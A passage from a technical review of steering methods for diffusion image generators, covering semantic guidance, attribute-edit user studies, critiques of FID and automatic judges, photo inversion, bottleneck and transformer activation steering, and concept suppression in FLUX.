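| Momentum | None | A late edit is too weak | The edit spreads or overshoots |

A low scale, a high threshold or a long warm-up can make a concept faint. Raising the scale is a sensible first step, because *SEGA* found that a wide range of scales works.

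### Robustness, uniqueness and monotonicity

*SEGA* claims that its directions are robust, unique, monotonic and isolated. It supports isolation with a user study, discussed below, and the other three properties mainly with example pictures.

Robustness means that a prompt naming only the concept works on many kinds of image, without any instruction about where the concept should go. In the examples, the prompt "glasses" adds glasses in a sensible place to pictures from several domains. The user study confirms this for portraits, but the examples are the only evidence for other subjects.

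"Uniqueness" is a misleading name for the claim that a stored direction works on other images. The "glasses" edit transferred only between pictures with the same seed and a similar composition, probably because the stored numbers encode a location as well as a concept. Portraits from the same seed tend to have the eyes in the same place, so the edit puts the glasses in the right position. A direction that stood for glasses in general should work from any seed, so this result is evidence against a single, reusable "glasses" direction among the noise estimates. When the transfer failed, no glasses appeared, but the picture wasn't visibly damaged.

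An edit is monotonic if a larger edit scale gives more of the concept. *SEGA* shows a face that changes gradually from a frown to a smile, and a crowded boulevard from which the method removes people and trees in stages, independently of each other.

In *SliderEdit++*, Zarei, Nag and colleagues (2026) tested a related claim on a larger scale. They took 285 images, each with a written edit instruction, and produced every edit at eight strengths. Two AI models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, then compared images at neighbouring strengths and judged which showed the edit more strongly. One method tested was plain guidance scaling, which blends the image model's predictions with and without the edit. For this method, the judges picked the image with the higher setting only 64% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

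This test did not cover semantic guidance, and it may be too strict, because it counted ties as failures and neighbouring strengths can be hard to tell apart. Still, it suggests that a few well-chosen strips of pictures are weak evidence. Zarei and colleagues point out that visible features depend on the prediction in a highly nonlinear way, so small, even changes in the prediction can change the picture abruptly. Anyone who relies on the strength of an edit should generate pictures at a whole series of strengths and look at all of them.

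### The face study

*SEGA*'s main experiment used 250 faces, each from a different seed, with the prompt "an image of the face of a random person". It tested adding ten attributes, one at a time, and removing nine of them. For each image and attribute, three paid crowd workers answered a question such as "Is the person wearing glasses?" with yes, no or cannot tell. Each batch included three real photographs with known answers, and the study discarded the batch if the worker got these wrong.

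The success rates cover only images on which at least two workers agreed and which lacked the attribute before the edit, or had it if the edit was meant to remove it.

| Attribute | Success adding it (images) | Success removing it (images) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 100.0% (241) | – |
| Glasses | 100.0% (243) | 100.0% (6) |
| Smile | 99.3% (146) | 94.4% (93) |
| Hat | 99.0% (210) | 90.3% (31) |
| Makeup | 99.0% (197) | 95.2% (21) |
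| Beard | 97.0% (135) | 89.9% (111) |
| Curls | 97.0% (173) | 98.0% (50) |
| Grey hair | 91.2% (165) | 82.7% (52) |
| Bangs | 82.7% (192) | 98.5% (38) |
| Baldness | 82.1% (220) | 83.3% (18) |
| Overall | 95.0% (1,922) | 92.1% (420) |

*SEGA* attributes the low score for baldness to the settings. Long hair can fill much of a portrait, so removing it takes a stronger edit than the study used. The paper attributes the low score for bangs to the annotators, many of whom were not native English speakers and may not have known the word. They reached a majority on only 86.2% of those images. Edits meant to remove a beard or grey hair often reduced it without removing it completely.

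Leaving out images without a majority makes the results look slightly better. If we count them as failures, the overall rate for adding an attribute falls from 95.0% to about 92%, and the rates for baldness and bangs fall to about 75% and 71%, so most of the edits still worked. The questions covered only whether the attribute was there, so these rates don't measure whether the face still looked like the same person.

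### Do edits interfere with each other?

Isolation means that several edits can run at once without disturbing one another. *SEGA* tested two combinations of four edits each. The beard combination added glasses, a smile, curls and a beard, and all four were present in 90.7% of the images. The hat combination removed a smile, added makeup and a hat, and changed the person's gender to female, and all four edits succeeded in 75.6% of cases. The samples were small, with 55 beard images and 45 hat images. Annotators reached a majority on 98.2% of the beard images but only 81.8% of the hat images.

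*SEGA* argues that if two of the four edits had excluded each other, the success rate would have been zero. That rules out only the most extreme kind of interference. For a stricter test, we can multiply the success rates of the edits when each is applied alone, which predicts the combined rate if the edits are independent:

$$\text{beard: } 1.000 \times 0.993 \times 0.970 \times 0.970 = 93.4\%$$

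$$\text{hat: } 0.944 \times 0.990 \times 0.990 \times 1.000 = 92.5\%$$

The beard combination falls short of its prediction by less than three percentage points, or one or two images. The hat combination falls short by 17 points, or seven or eight images out of 45, which is hard to attribute to chance. Much of this shortfall comes from the hats, which appeared in 99.0% of images when added on their own but in 88.6% as part of the combination.

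Interference would explain this, but so might the difference in starting faces. The hat combination started only from smiling men without a hat or makeup, while the rates for single edits come from a broader mix of faces. The lower agreement among annotators may also have contributed.

The study also reports the success rate of each attribute within the combined edits. The products of these rates are 94.7% for the beard combination and 84.6% for the hat combination, again higher than the observed rates. But this comparison can't test for interference, because any interference would already have lowered the rates being multiplied.

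These rates also cannot all refer to the same images. In the beard combination, the smile failed in 3.6% of cases and the curls in 1.8%, while the other two edits never failed. Even if these failures never overlapped, only 5.4% of the images would lack an attribute, so at least 94.6% should have had all four. For the hat combination, the minimum is 84.0%. The observed rates of images with all four attributes are below these minimums, presumably because the annotators agreed on different images for different questions. The data show that four edits can usually work together, but are too rough to rule out any effect of one edit on another.

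A more direct test is to change the strength of one edit and check whether the other attributes stay the same. Zarei and colleagues do this for sliders by moving one slider while holding the others fixed, then measuring how much the image's match with the other attributes' descriptions varies.

### Comparison with other methods

*SEGA* also compared semantic guidance with three other methods by having users judge whether each edit had succeeded. Composable Diffusion, by Liu and colleagues, adds up complete differences between noise estimates. Prompt-to-Prompt changes the prompt but reuses the original picture's cross-attention patterns to preserve its layout. Wu and colleagues' method mixes text embeddings.

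| Kind of edit | Semantic guidance | Composable Diffusion | Prompt-to-Prompt | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several edits at once | 80.0% | 35.0% | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Small changes | 90.9% | 72.0% | 68.0% | 65.4% |
| Style | 90.0% | 100.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| Removing an object | 30.0% | 35.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 72.7% | 60.5% | 43.3% | 41.4% |

To avoid picking flattering examples, the researchers chose the best settings for each method on seeds below 100, then tested them on the first usable seeds from 100 upwards. However, judging from the percentages, there were probably only about 20 to 26 images per kind of edit, so the difference in removing objects could be a single image. The average also gives equal weight to all four kinds, and most of semantic guidance's lead over Composable Diffusion comes from edits that combine several concepts.

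Success rates don't measure how much of the original picture an edit preserves. Among image pairs where both methods succeeded, users judged the semantic guidance image closer to the original in 83% of cases and the Composable Diffusion image closer in 13%. This supports changing only the largest entries, although the two methods also differ in their warm-up and momentum.

### Why the improvement in FID is weak evidence

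*SEGA* reports that editing improved the quality of the faces. The evidence is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a common score for comparing two sets of images. It uses Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, to turn each image into a vector of 2,048 features. With $\mu$ for the average vector of a set and $\Sigma$ for its covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together,

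$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower score means the two sets are more alike. The unedited images scored 117.73 against FFHQ, a large collection of face photographs, and the edited images scored 59.86.

One problem is that 250 faces are far too few to estimate a covariance matrix for 2,048 features well, since it has about two million separate entries. Small samples push the score up. In *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026), which used medical images and a different feature network, cutting the sample from 600 images to 60 raised the score by 25%, even though the images came from the same model. Larger samples don't always solve the problem. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) cites an artificial example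 in which scores from 50,000 samples consistently rank two distributions in the wrong order.

*Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) found that the size of this bias differs from model to model, so even two sets of equal size may not be comparable. *SEGA*'s study applied ten attributes to 250 faces, so there may have been many more edited images than originals, in which case the bias would have favoured the edited set.

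Sample size alone probably doesn't explain why the score halved, but the edits also changed what the pictures contain. Real portraits include smiles, glasses and hats, and adding these makes the set more like FFHQ even if no single image looks better. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) summarises research showing that FID depends on how well two sets match in the kinds of objects Inception learned to recognise, which makes FID particularly misleading for faces. The same research found that FID rates diffusion models' faces less favourably than people do.

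*SEGA* also gives examples of edits removing an odd-looking artefact from a face. The effect may well be real, since the push adds guidance to the part of the image it changes. Researchers could measure it by showing people the original and edited images side by side and asking which looks better.

### Automatic judges can fail on generated images

*SEGA* originally planned to label the 250 faces with a classifier trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The classifier was over 95% accurate on CelebA photographs held out from training, but on the generated faces its accuracy for some attributes was below 20%. Random guessing would give 50% on a yes-or-no question, so the classifier was systematically wrong about those attributes, and *SEGA* used human annotators instead.

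A classifier that is accurate on photographs may therefore still judge generated images poorly, and strong steering may move images even further from those it was trained on. Before relying on a classifier, researchers should compare its labels with human labels on a sample of the images it will score, including edited ones.

This also matters for *SEGA*'s safety experiment, which relies on automatic classifiers. *SEGA* steered Stable Diffusion away from Schramowski and colleagues' list of inappropriate concepts, using their test prompts. The share of images that the classifiers flagged fell from 38% to 11% overall, from 29% to 4% for sexual content, and from 51% to 19% for shocking content. Because these classifiers often flag harmless images, the remaining 11% may include many false alarms. The classifiers may also miss some inappropriate images that steering has made look unusual.

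An average can also hide bad cases. In a batch of 25 prompts, the worst prompt was still expected to produce flagged images 68% of the time, down from 97%. The overall result doesn't show that semantic guidance is safer than Schramowski and colleagues' method, because *SEGA* uses settings chosen to match that method's second-strongest version.

A different problem arises when researchers use the same classifier to train a direction and to test it. Chang and colleagues trained an embedding for "dog" in this way and applied it to pictures of cats. When they plotted the classifier's features, the edited images were near the centre of the images of real dogs. But the embedding had been trained to produce images that the classifier labels as dogs, so this is weak evidence that the edit captures what a dog looks like.

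### Measuring success and preservation together

A good edit adds the concept and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. Many studies measure these two things separately. A CLIP score estimates how well the edited image matches a text description. LPIPS measures how different two images look by comparing their features in a neural network, and is 0 for identical images.

Zhu, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *GIDE* that an unedited copy of the original can earn a high CLIP score, because the score doesn't separate small local changes from the rest of the picture. A copy also gets a perfect LPIPS score. Chang and colleagues compare several methods using LPIPS and find that theirs changes faces less than semantic guidance for three of four attributes. For lipstick, their method scores 0.18 and semantic guidance scores 0.42. Without success rates for the same edits, we can't tell how much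 of such a difference comes from weaker edits.

Newer tests are designed to close these loopholes. *When Text-to-Image Helps Editing* (2026) uses one called GEdit, in which an AI judge scores each edit from 0 to 10 for following the instruction and for preserving the rest of the image. The lower of these two scores is multiplied by a similar score for visual quality, and the final score is the square root of the product. For example, if an edit adds perfect glasses but replaces the face, it might get 9 for following the instruction, 2 for preservation and 9 for quality. Its final score would be $\sqrt{2 \times 9} \approx 4.2$.

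Another benchmark, GIE-Bench, compares the pixels outside the region that the edit is supposed to change. Zhu and colleagues object that it sets this region in advance, though the edit may change a different one. Their test therefore locates the region after the edit. They combine pixel comparisons with AI judges, which can miss small distortions.

AI judges also disagree with people quite often. *EditReward* (2025) compared several judges' choices between edits with people's choices on the GenAI-Bench benchmark. GPT-5 agreed with people 59.6% of the time, and a model trained specifically for the task agreed 65.7% of the time. For a handful of edits, looking at the images is still the best check.

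### Editing real photographs

Semantic guidance as described so far edits pictures that the model is generating. To edit a photograph, a program must first find a run of the model that reproduces it, a process called inversion. Running the denoising loop backwards finds such a run only approximately, because small errors add up over the steps, and the guidance needed for editing amplifies these errors.

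Brack, Friedrich and colleagues (2023), in *LEDITS++*, combined semantic guidance with a different kind of inversion. It uses a sampler that adds fresh noise $z_t$ at each step. The method works as follows:

1. Encode the photograph as a latent image and mix it with noise at every level, drawing new noise each time. This gives a series of noisy images $x_1, \dots, x_T$.
2. At each step, run the denoiser and compute $\hat\mu_t$, the sampler's next image before it adds fresh noise.
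3. Solve for the noise that would lead exactly to the next image in the series: $z_t = (x_{t-1} - \hat\mu_t)/\sigma_t$.
4. Run the sampler again with these stored values of $z_t$, adding the edit term to the noise estimate.

Any error in the denoiser's prediction goes into $z_t$, so without an edit the run returns exactly to the original latent image, although the encoder and decoder still lose a little detail. Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues introduced this kind of inversion for the original sampler, and Brack and colleagues adapted it to a faster one that needs about 20 steps.

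*LEDITS++* tested several methods on 100 photographs. Running the denoiser backwards took 37 seconds and left an average error of 0.22 in the latent image. The paper's own method left no error and took 1.8 seconds, compared with 10.4 seconds for the earlier version.

The method also restricts edits more tightly than *SEGA*. The largest entries in the difference between noise estimates often follow the edges of objects, including objects unrelated to the edit. Brack and colleagues therefore make a second mask from the cross-attention layers, which shows roughly where the image matches the words of the edit prompt, and change only the entries that pass both masks. They checked the masks against hand-drawn outlines of 29,307 objects, and the combination located objects clearly better than either mask alone. The drawback is that reading the attention layers requires access to the inside of the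 denoiser.

In a test with 120 photographs and instructions, people judged the edit successful for 87% with SDXL and 79% with Stable Diffusion 1.5. For every photograph, Brack and colleagues generated 72 versions with different seeds and settings and picked the best by hand. The 87% is therefore the share of edits for which at least one version was good, and a user who tries once should expect a lower rate. For the same reason, these figures are not comparable with the 95% in *SEGA*'s face study.

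Edits can also fail for reasons other than the settings. An instruction to make a cat stand up worked but also changed its fur and tail, because the prompt "a standing cat" doesn't describe that particular cat. No setting could make a giraffe sit down in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the model never produced a sitting giraffe from a prompt in 100 attempts either. SDXL could do both. A failed edit may therefore reflect the model's limits, and trying the concept as an ordinary prompt is a quick way to check.

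Editing with newer models that predict velocity does not always require inversion. According to *Instance-Specific Classifier-Free Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion/Flow-Based Editing* (2026), the method *FlowEdit* (2024) adds the same noise to the original and to the partly edited image at each step. It runs the model on the noisy original with a description of the original, and on the noisy edited image with a description of the desired result. It then uses the difference between the two predictions to update the edited image directly. *FlowSlider* (2026) reports that adjusting the strength of the edit by simply multiplying this update by a number is typically unstable.

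### Instruction-following editors

Many current tools edit photographs without any of these settings. The user uploads a picture and writes an instruction such as "give her glasses". *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025) describes one such editor, a diffusion transformer that takes the original image and the instruction as a single sequence and generates the edited image. The model takes 3 to 5 seconds to edit a 1024 × 1024 pixel picture and can make several edits in a row while keeping a character recognisable.

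*Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026) tests many of the latest editors, including GPT-Image-2.5 Flare, Nano Banana 2 and Qwen-Image-3.0. In *MIEScore* (2026), people rated twelve editors on tasks that combine several source images, and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana Pro followed instructions best. The strongest editors have a particular advantage in edits that require knowledge, where *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) gives Nano Banana Pro a score of 3.89 and Qwen-Image-Edit, the best open model in its comparison, 1.74. On basic edits, the best open models did about as well as some closed ones.

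Semantic guidance offers more control over the strength of an edit than instruction-following editors do. *SliderEdit* (2025) reports that these editors apply each instruction at a fixed strength. It trains a small add-on that suppresses the edit, and a slider controls how much of the add-on to use. *Kontinuous Kontext* (2025) instead trains the editor to accept a number for the strength, using artificial images of partly completed edits.

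Zarei and colleagues found that these sliders still change the image in jumps. They added a training penalty to keep the prediction halfway between two slider positions close to the average of the predictions at those positions, and a similar penalty on the visible content. With these penalties, 78% of steps between neighbouring strengths were in the right order, compared with 70% for the best earlier method. For pictures with several sliders, they also penalised any overlap between the directions in which two edits move the prediction. Semantic guidance has no such training and relies on each edit changing only a few entries.

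An instruction-following editor is usually more convenient for someone who only wants a finished picture, but it is less suitable for finding out what an image generator has learned about a concept. Its developers trained it to carry out edits, so a successful edit may reflect that extra training, whereas semantic guidance leaves the original model's weights unchanged. The closed models also don't let outsiders read or change their noise estimates.

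## Steering inside the network

Semantic guidance changes the denoiser's output, while the other main approach changes the activations inside it. The later layers then turn the altered activations into a new noise estimate. This lets researchers compute a vector for "smiling" once and use it on many images.

Kwon and colleagues developed the approach for the U-Net. Their main models each generate one kind of picture, such as faces, dogs, churches or bedrooms. Because these models take no prompt, they can't be steered with the difference between a prompted and an unprompted estimate, so the meaning of an edit has to come from another network.

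### Changing half of a sampling step

Their method, Asyrp (short for "asymmetric reverse process"), uses a sampler that adds no fresh noise while the edit is running. Each step of this sampler is a sum of two parts:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\underbrace{\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}}_{P_t}\;+\;\underbrace{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon}_{D_t}$$

$P_t$ is the finished picture that the current noise estimate implies. $D_t$ points back towards the noisy image: it returns some of the estimated noise, so that the result has the right amount for the next step. Asyrp changes $P_t$ and leaves $D_t$ alone:

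1. Run the denoiser on $x_t$ as usual to get the noise estimate $\epsilon$.
2. Run it again on the same $x_t$, this time adding a vector $\Delta h$ to the activations at the bottleneck. This gives a second estimate, $\tilde\epsilon$.
3. Compute $P_t$ from $\tilde\epsilon$ and $D_t$ from $\epsilon$.
4. Combine them as in the formula and go on to the next step.

In their face model, the bottleneck is an 8 × 8 grid with 512 numbers at each position. That makes 32,768 numbers, compared with 196,608 colour values in the 256 × 256 pixel image.

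The edit runs only in the early steps, before the picture's content is settled. For a smile, it runs from step 1,000 down to step 513, and for turning a photograph into a self-portrait by Frida Kahlo, it continues to step 321. Ordinary denoising follows, and over the last 167 steps the sampler adds fresh noise, which sharpens fine detail.

### Learning the shift from CLIP

Kwon and colleagues find $\Delta h$ by training. They use CLIP, which turns both images and texts into vectors, and compare two differences. $\Delta T$ is CLIP's vector for "smiling face" minus its vector for "face". $\Delta I$ is its vector for the edited $P_t$ minus its vector for the original one. Training minimises

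$$\lambda_{\text{CLIP}}\left(1-\frac{\Delta I\cdot\Delta T}{\lVert\Delta I\rVert\,\lVert\Delta T\rVert}\right)+\lambda_{\text{recon}}\,\big|P_t^{\text{edit}}-P_t^{\text{source}}\big|$$

The first term is smallest when the picture changes in the same direction as the text, and the second penalises every change to the picture. For a smile, the first term has a weight of 0.8 and the second about 2.7. The second weight is smaller for attributes that require a larger change.

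Optimising a separate $\Delta h$ for each step requires many iterations and a carefully tuned learning rate. Kwon and colleagues therefore train a small two-layer network that takes the bottleneck activations and the step number and outputs $\Delta h$. Training uses 1,000 images and takes about 20 minutes on three GPUs. The denoiser's weights stay frozen.

Most of the edits they show therefore come from a shift that depends on the image. To test whether a fixed vector would work, they averaged the shifts from 20 images and applied the average to others. The results were almost identical for familiar attributes such as "young", and averaging over the steps as well changed little. The fixed vector gave slightly different images for attributes far from the training pictures, such as the style of a Pixar film.

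### Properties of the bottleneck space

Kwon and colleagues claim that the bottleneck space has four useful properties:

- **The same shift makes the same change in different images.** A shift optimised to make one person smile also made others smile. A shift of the noise estimate, optimised in the same way on one image, distorted the others.
- **The size of the shift controls the size of the change.** Reversing the sign worked too, although training had used only positive values. Adding the shifts for several attributes combined their effects.
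- **Shifts do little damage.** A random vector as long as the smile shift left a realistic picture with small changes. A random shift of the noise estimate, matched in the same way, left a badly distorted one.
- **The shift is roughly the same at every step.** This is why averaging over the steps works.

The evidence for all four is mainly example pictures. The choice of layer has somewhat broader support, because Kwon and colleagues repeated the training at the other layers of the U-Net. Shifts in the first six layers hardly changed the image. Shifts in the layers on either side of the bottleneck worked but were difficult to tune, and shifts in most later layers produced severe artefacts.

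The properties also hold best for models trained on a narrow range of images. In a model trained on ImageNet, which covers a thousand kinds of object, Kwon and colleagues found that a single orange, a pile of oranges and a sliced orange had different bottleneck activations, so they had to collect similar images before they could learn a direction. They also report that Asyrp seldom changes the overall style of a picture or the objects around the main one.

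Eighty people compared Asyrp's edits with those of DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole denoiser for each attribute. The table gives the share of choices that went to Asyrp.

| Pictures | Clearer image | More natural attribute | Better overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, familiar attributes | 98.4% | 88.1% | 94.9% |
| Faces, unfamiliar attributes | 71.6% | 59.8% | 63.1% |
| Churches | 73.2% | 71.8% | 76.8% |

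The top row is the least reliable because Kwon and colleagues trained the DiffusionCLIP models for it themselves. It covers only "smiling" and "sad", for which DiffusionCLIP's developers had published no trained models. In the other two rows they used the published models, and Asyrp's lead was much smaller. The fresh noise added at the end of Asyrp's run probably also improved its clarity results, since Kwon and colleagues attribute most of the loss of quality to the sampler, not the edit. On faces, an automatic comparison of outlines favoured DiffusionCLIP, which preserved 89.9% of the original layout for the Pixar style, compared with 76.5% for Asyrp. Kwon and colleagues respond that a Pixar face should have a different shape.

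### Does a shift of the noise estimate cancel out?

Kwon and colleagues changed only one of the two parts because of a theorem that shifting the noise estimate in both has a negligible effect on the next noisy image. *SEGA* shifts the estimate in both parts and presents its results as refuting the view that noise estimates are unsuitable for semantic control.

The cancellation itself is real. If we add a shift $\Delta\epsilon$ to the estimate everywhere in the sampling formula, $x_{t-1}$ changes by

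$$\left(-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}}+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\right)\Delta\epsilon$$

At a step in the middle of the run, with $\bar\alpha_t = 0.50$ and $\bar\alpha_{t-1} = 0.52$, a shift of 1 in the predicted noise changes the next noisy image by −0.721 through the predicted picture and by +0.693 through the noise that is added back. These nearly cancel, leaving a change of only −0.028. Asyrp uses the shifted noise only to compute the predicted picture, so the change is −0.721, about 25 times as large.

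But the shift's effect is "negligible" only for a single step. The factor of −0.028 multiplies the whole noise estimate as well as the shift. If it were small enough to ignore over all the steps, the denoiser's output could be ignored too, and the sampler would never produce a picture. Classifier-free guidance also changes the estimate in both parts of the step, and it changes the image completely.

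We can work out how much the small movements add up to. Write $r_t=\sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t}$ for the ratio of noise to picture at step $t$. Dividing the sampling formula by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}$ gives

$$\frac{x_{t-1}}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}}=\frac{x_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}+(r_{t-1}-r_t)\,\epsilon$$

If the shift $\Delta\epsilon$ is the same at every step, the intermediate terms cancel and its contributions add up to $(r_{\text{end}}-r_{\text{start}})\,\Delta\epsilon$. A constant shift of 1 from the middle of the run ($r=1$) to the end ($r=0$) changes the finished picture's pixel values by −1, which is half their usual range of −1 to 1. Using more steps makes each change smaller but leaves the total the same. This sum ignores the altered image's effect on the denoiser's later predictions, which may strengthen or undo the change.

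With Asyrp's one-sided shift, by contrast, the total effect grows with the number of steps. In these units, a single step in the middle of the run moves the picture by −1, as much as the two-sided shift does over the rest of the run. This is consistent with how Kwon and colleagues adjust the shift, dividing it by 25 when they train with 40 steps and generate with 1,000.

The paper's own test of the theorem added random noise to both parts, and the picture looked identical to the original. But random noise is a poor substitute for a concept, because a denoiser is trained to remove it. An edit difference pushes towards pictures that are likely under the model, and *SEGA* pushes in a similar direction at each step.

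In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) tested whether bottleneck shifts need Asyrp's asymmetry. When they let the shift affect both parts of each step, the edits still worked. Asyrp made the edits stronger, but enlarging the symmetric shift gave very similar pictures. Since the symmetric version runs the denoiser only once per step instead of twice, there is little reason to use the asymmetric one.

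*SEGA* thus refutes the claim that pushing on the noise estimate can't produce a semantic edit. It doesn't refute Kwon and colleagues' objection that a one-sided shift of the estimate can add an attribute to the image it was optimised on but ruins other images. *SEGA* avoids this problem by recomputing its direction for each image at every step, and its stored "glasses" direction failed when the composition changed. The evidence that a fixed vector transfers between images is still stronger for the bottleneck than for the noise estimate.

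### What the bottleneck leaves out

A U-Net's skip connections copy activations from the shrinking half of the network directly to the matching layers of the expanding half, bypassing the bottleneck. Haas and colleagues swapped all the bottleneck activations between two face images while keeping everything else the same. This exchanged features such as gender but not the backgrounds.

In *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models*, Jeong, Kwon and Uh did a similar experiment and got the person from one picture with the colours and background of the other, but the images were badly distorted. In an unmodified run, the sizes of the bottleneck activations and the matching skip activations have a correlation of roughly 0.3 or more. Between different images the correlation is about zero, so a transplant removes it. Blending the two images' bottleneck activations gradually,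 while keeping their overall size constant, reduced the distortion. Asyrp's small shifts mostly avoid this problem, but it limits how large the shifts can be.

Directions in the bottleneck space can also mix attributes. Haas and colleagues computed a "glasses" direction from labelled examples and measured its effects with CLIP. The score for glasses rose by 0.32, while those for age and gender changed by 0.68 and 0.66. They attribute such mixing to correlations in the training pictures, in which people with glasses may tend to be older. (There are ways to separate such directions, and to find new ones without any labels.)

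### Steering the attention layers of a transformer

A diffusion transformer has no bottleneck, so a researcher must choose which of its many blocks to steer. In models such as FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the researcher can also choose between two streams of vectors, one for the words of the prompt and one for the patches of the image. Inside each block, joint attention lets every vector take in information from both streams. FLUX.1 keeps the streams separate in its first 19 blocks and merges them in the later ones. It also receives the pooled embedding, a single vector that represents the whole prompt and adjusts the scale of the activations in the blocks.

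Dalva, Venkatesh and Yanardag (2024), in *FluxSpace*, steer the outputs of the joint attention layers in FLUX.1-dev. Their method resembles semantic guidance inside the network. Each attention layer produces three outputs: $l$ for the main prompt, $l_e$ for an edit prompt such as "eyeglasses", and $l_\varnothing$ for no text. They remove from $l_e$ everything that points in the same direction as $l_\varnothing$, and add the rest to $l$:

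$$l_e' = l_e-\frac{l_e\cdot l_\varnothing}{\lVert l_\varnothing\rVert^2}\,l_\varnothing,\qquad \hat l = l+\lambda_{\text{fine}}\,l_e'$$

Suppose the layer's output had two dimensions, with $l_e=(3,1)$ and $l_\varnothing=(2,0)$. Plain subtraction, as in semantic guidance, would give (1, 1). Subtracting the projection of $l_e$ onto $l_\varnothing$ instead gives (0, 1), which has no component in the direction of the text-free output. An optional mask restricts the change to patches that attend strongly to the edit prompt. Dalva and colleagues alter the style of the whole picture by changing the pooled embedding instead, with a second scale from 0 to 1.

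*FluxSpace* tested "eyeglasses" and "smile" edits on 60 images. Fifty people rated from 1 to 5 how well each edit showed the attribute while preserving the face. *FluxSpace* scored 4.19, the next-best method 3.34, and LEDITS++ 3.04. But LEDITS++ ran on a different model, SDXL, which may explain some of the gap. On automatic scores for eyeglasses, *FluxSpace* preserved the original better than LEDITS++ but matched the edit text less well, which suggests that it makes gentler edits.

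### Fixed vectors in the text stream

Like semantic guidance, *FluxSpace* has to recompute its direction at every step. Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026), in *SHIFT*, use fixed steering vectors, chiefly to keep FLUX.1 from drawing unwanted things. They build a vector as follows:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style". They use 20 pairs for an object or a style and 135 for nudity.
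2. Run the first denoising step for both prompts from the same seed. Record the text stream as it leaves each of the 19 blocks.
3. Subtract the recording without the concept from the one with it, and average over the pairs. Do this separately for each block and each position in the text.
4. Scale every resulting vector to length 1.

During generation, the program subtracts a multiple of these vectors from the activations to suppress the concept, or adds it to strengthen the concept. It then rescales each activation to its original length. It shifts the pooled embedding separately.

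Konovalova and colleagues steer the output of the whole block because changing only the update it adds would miss part of the concept's effect. A block receives a text state $X$ and adds an update $R$, so its output is $X^-+R^-$ without the concept and $X^++R^+$ with it. Changing only the update from $R^-$ to $R^+$ gives $X^-+R^+$, which still lacks the difference between the two incoming states. Changing the block's output can supply the whole difference. This argument is exact for a single pair and a single block, but only approximate for an average over many pairs. In a test on nudity, steering the blocks' outputs left 112 detections and gave an FID of 32.1 on ordinary captions, while steering the attention outputs left 122 detections and gave an FID of 33.9. The unsteered model's FID was 31.6.

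The steering strength adjusts to the prompt:

$$\alpha=\gamma\,\eta\,c$$

The constant $\gamma$ is the base strength. The gate $c$ measures how similar the prompt's embedding is to the concept's, and is limited to between 0 and 0.15. The factor $\eta$ comes from a simple classifier that uses the activations to estimate the probability $p$ that the concept is present. It is roughly $p/(1-p)$, capped at 20. For $\gamma=225$, $c=0.15$ and $p=0.5$, $\alpha$ is 225 × 1 × 0.15 ≈ 34. When Konovalova and colleagues suppressed the cartoon dog Snoopy, the strength was typically about 28 on prompts for Snoopy and 1 on prompts for other subjects.

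### What the fixed vectors achieved

The largest test used the 4,703 prompts of Schramowski and colleagues and FLUX.1-schnell, the version that needs only four steps. An automatic detector found 612 exposed body parts in the unsteered images, 105 in the steered ones, and 342 in those from the best of five methods that change the model's weights. Several of these five methods were designed for older models and had no recommended settings for FLUX, so they may have performed below their best. The counts also include bare feet, armpits and bellies. For breasts and genitals alone, steering reduced detections from 200 to 34.

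A keyword filter could not have done this, because only 72 of the prompts name nudity in any form. The Snoopy vector likewise worked on "Charlie Brown's dog". Konovalova and colleagues did not test prompts optimised to get past the steering.

They also suppressed seven kinds of inappropriate content together. The share of flagged images fell from 40.6% to 14.0%, and images matched ordinary captions slightly less well. The vectors for these categories were nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89 among six of them. Adding them therefore pushes mostly along one shared direction, so the test provides little evidence about combining unrelated concepts.

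Small objects were much harder to remove. At the highest strength tested, glasses still appeared in 52% of images, down from 93%, and hats in 48%, down from 90%. Steering also changed the rest of the picture. Averaged over glasses, hats and smiles, the LPIPS distance outside the object's region rose from 0.27 at the lowest strength to 0.54 at the highest. Konovalova and colleagues do not claim that the method can edit one part of an image without changing the rest.

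To find out where and when steering matters, they steered different parts of the network and measured how well the images matched the word "Snoopy". Lower scores mean that Snoopy was suppressed more effectively.

| What they steered | Score for "Snoopy" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.0 |
| Pooled embedding only | 26.5 |
| Early blocks, all steps | 21.7 |
| Middle blocks, all steps | 24.9 |
| Late blocks, all steps | 26.2 |
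| All blocks, first two steps | 18.8 |
| All blocks, last two steps | 26.5 |
| All blocks, all steps | 18.7 |

Most of the effect of steering comes from the early blocks and early steps. Steering all blocks in the last two steps had no more effect than steering the pooled embedding alone. Using a separate vector for each step worked no better than reusing the one from the first step, which makes sense if the text stream has little effect on the later steps.

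The vectors also transfer between related models. FLUX.1-dev produced 605 detections without steering, 152 with vectors computed from its own activations, and 156 with vectors from FLUX.1-schnell. The method doesn't depend on classifier-free guidance, so it works on distilled models that semantic guidance can't easily steer.

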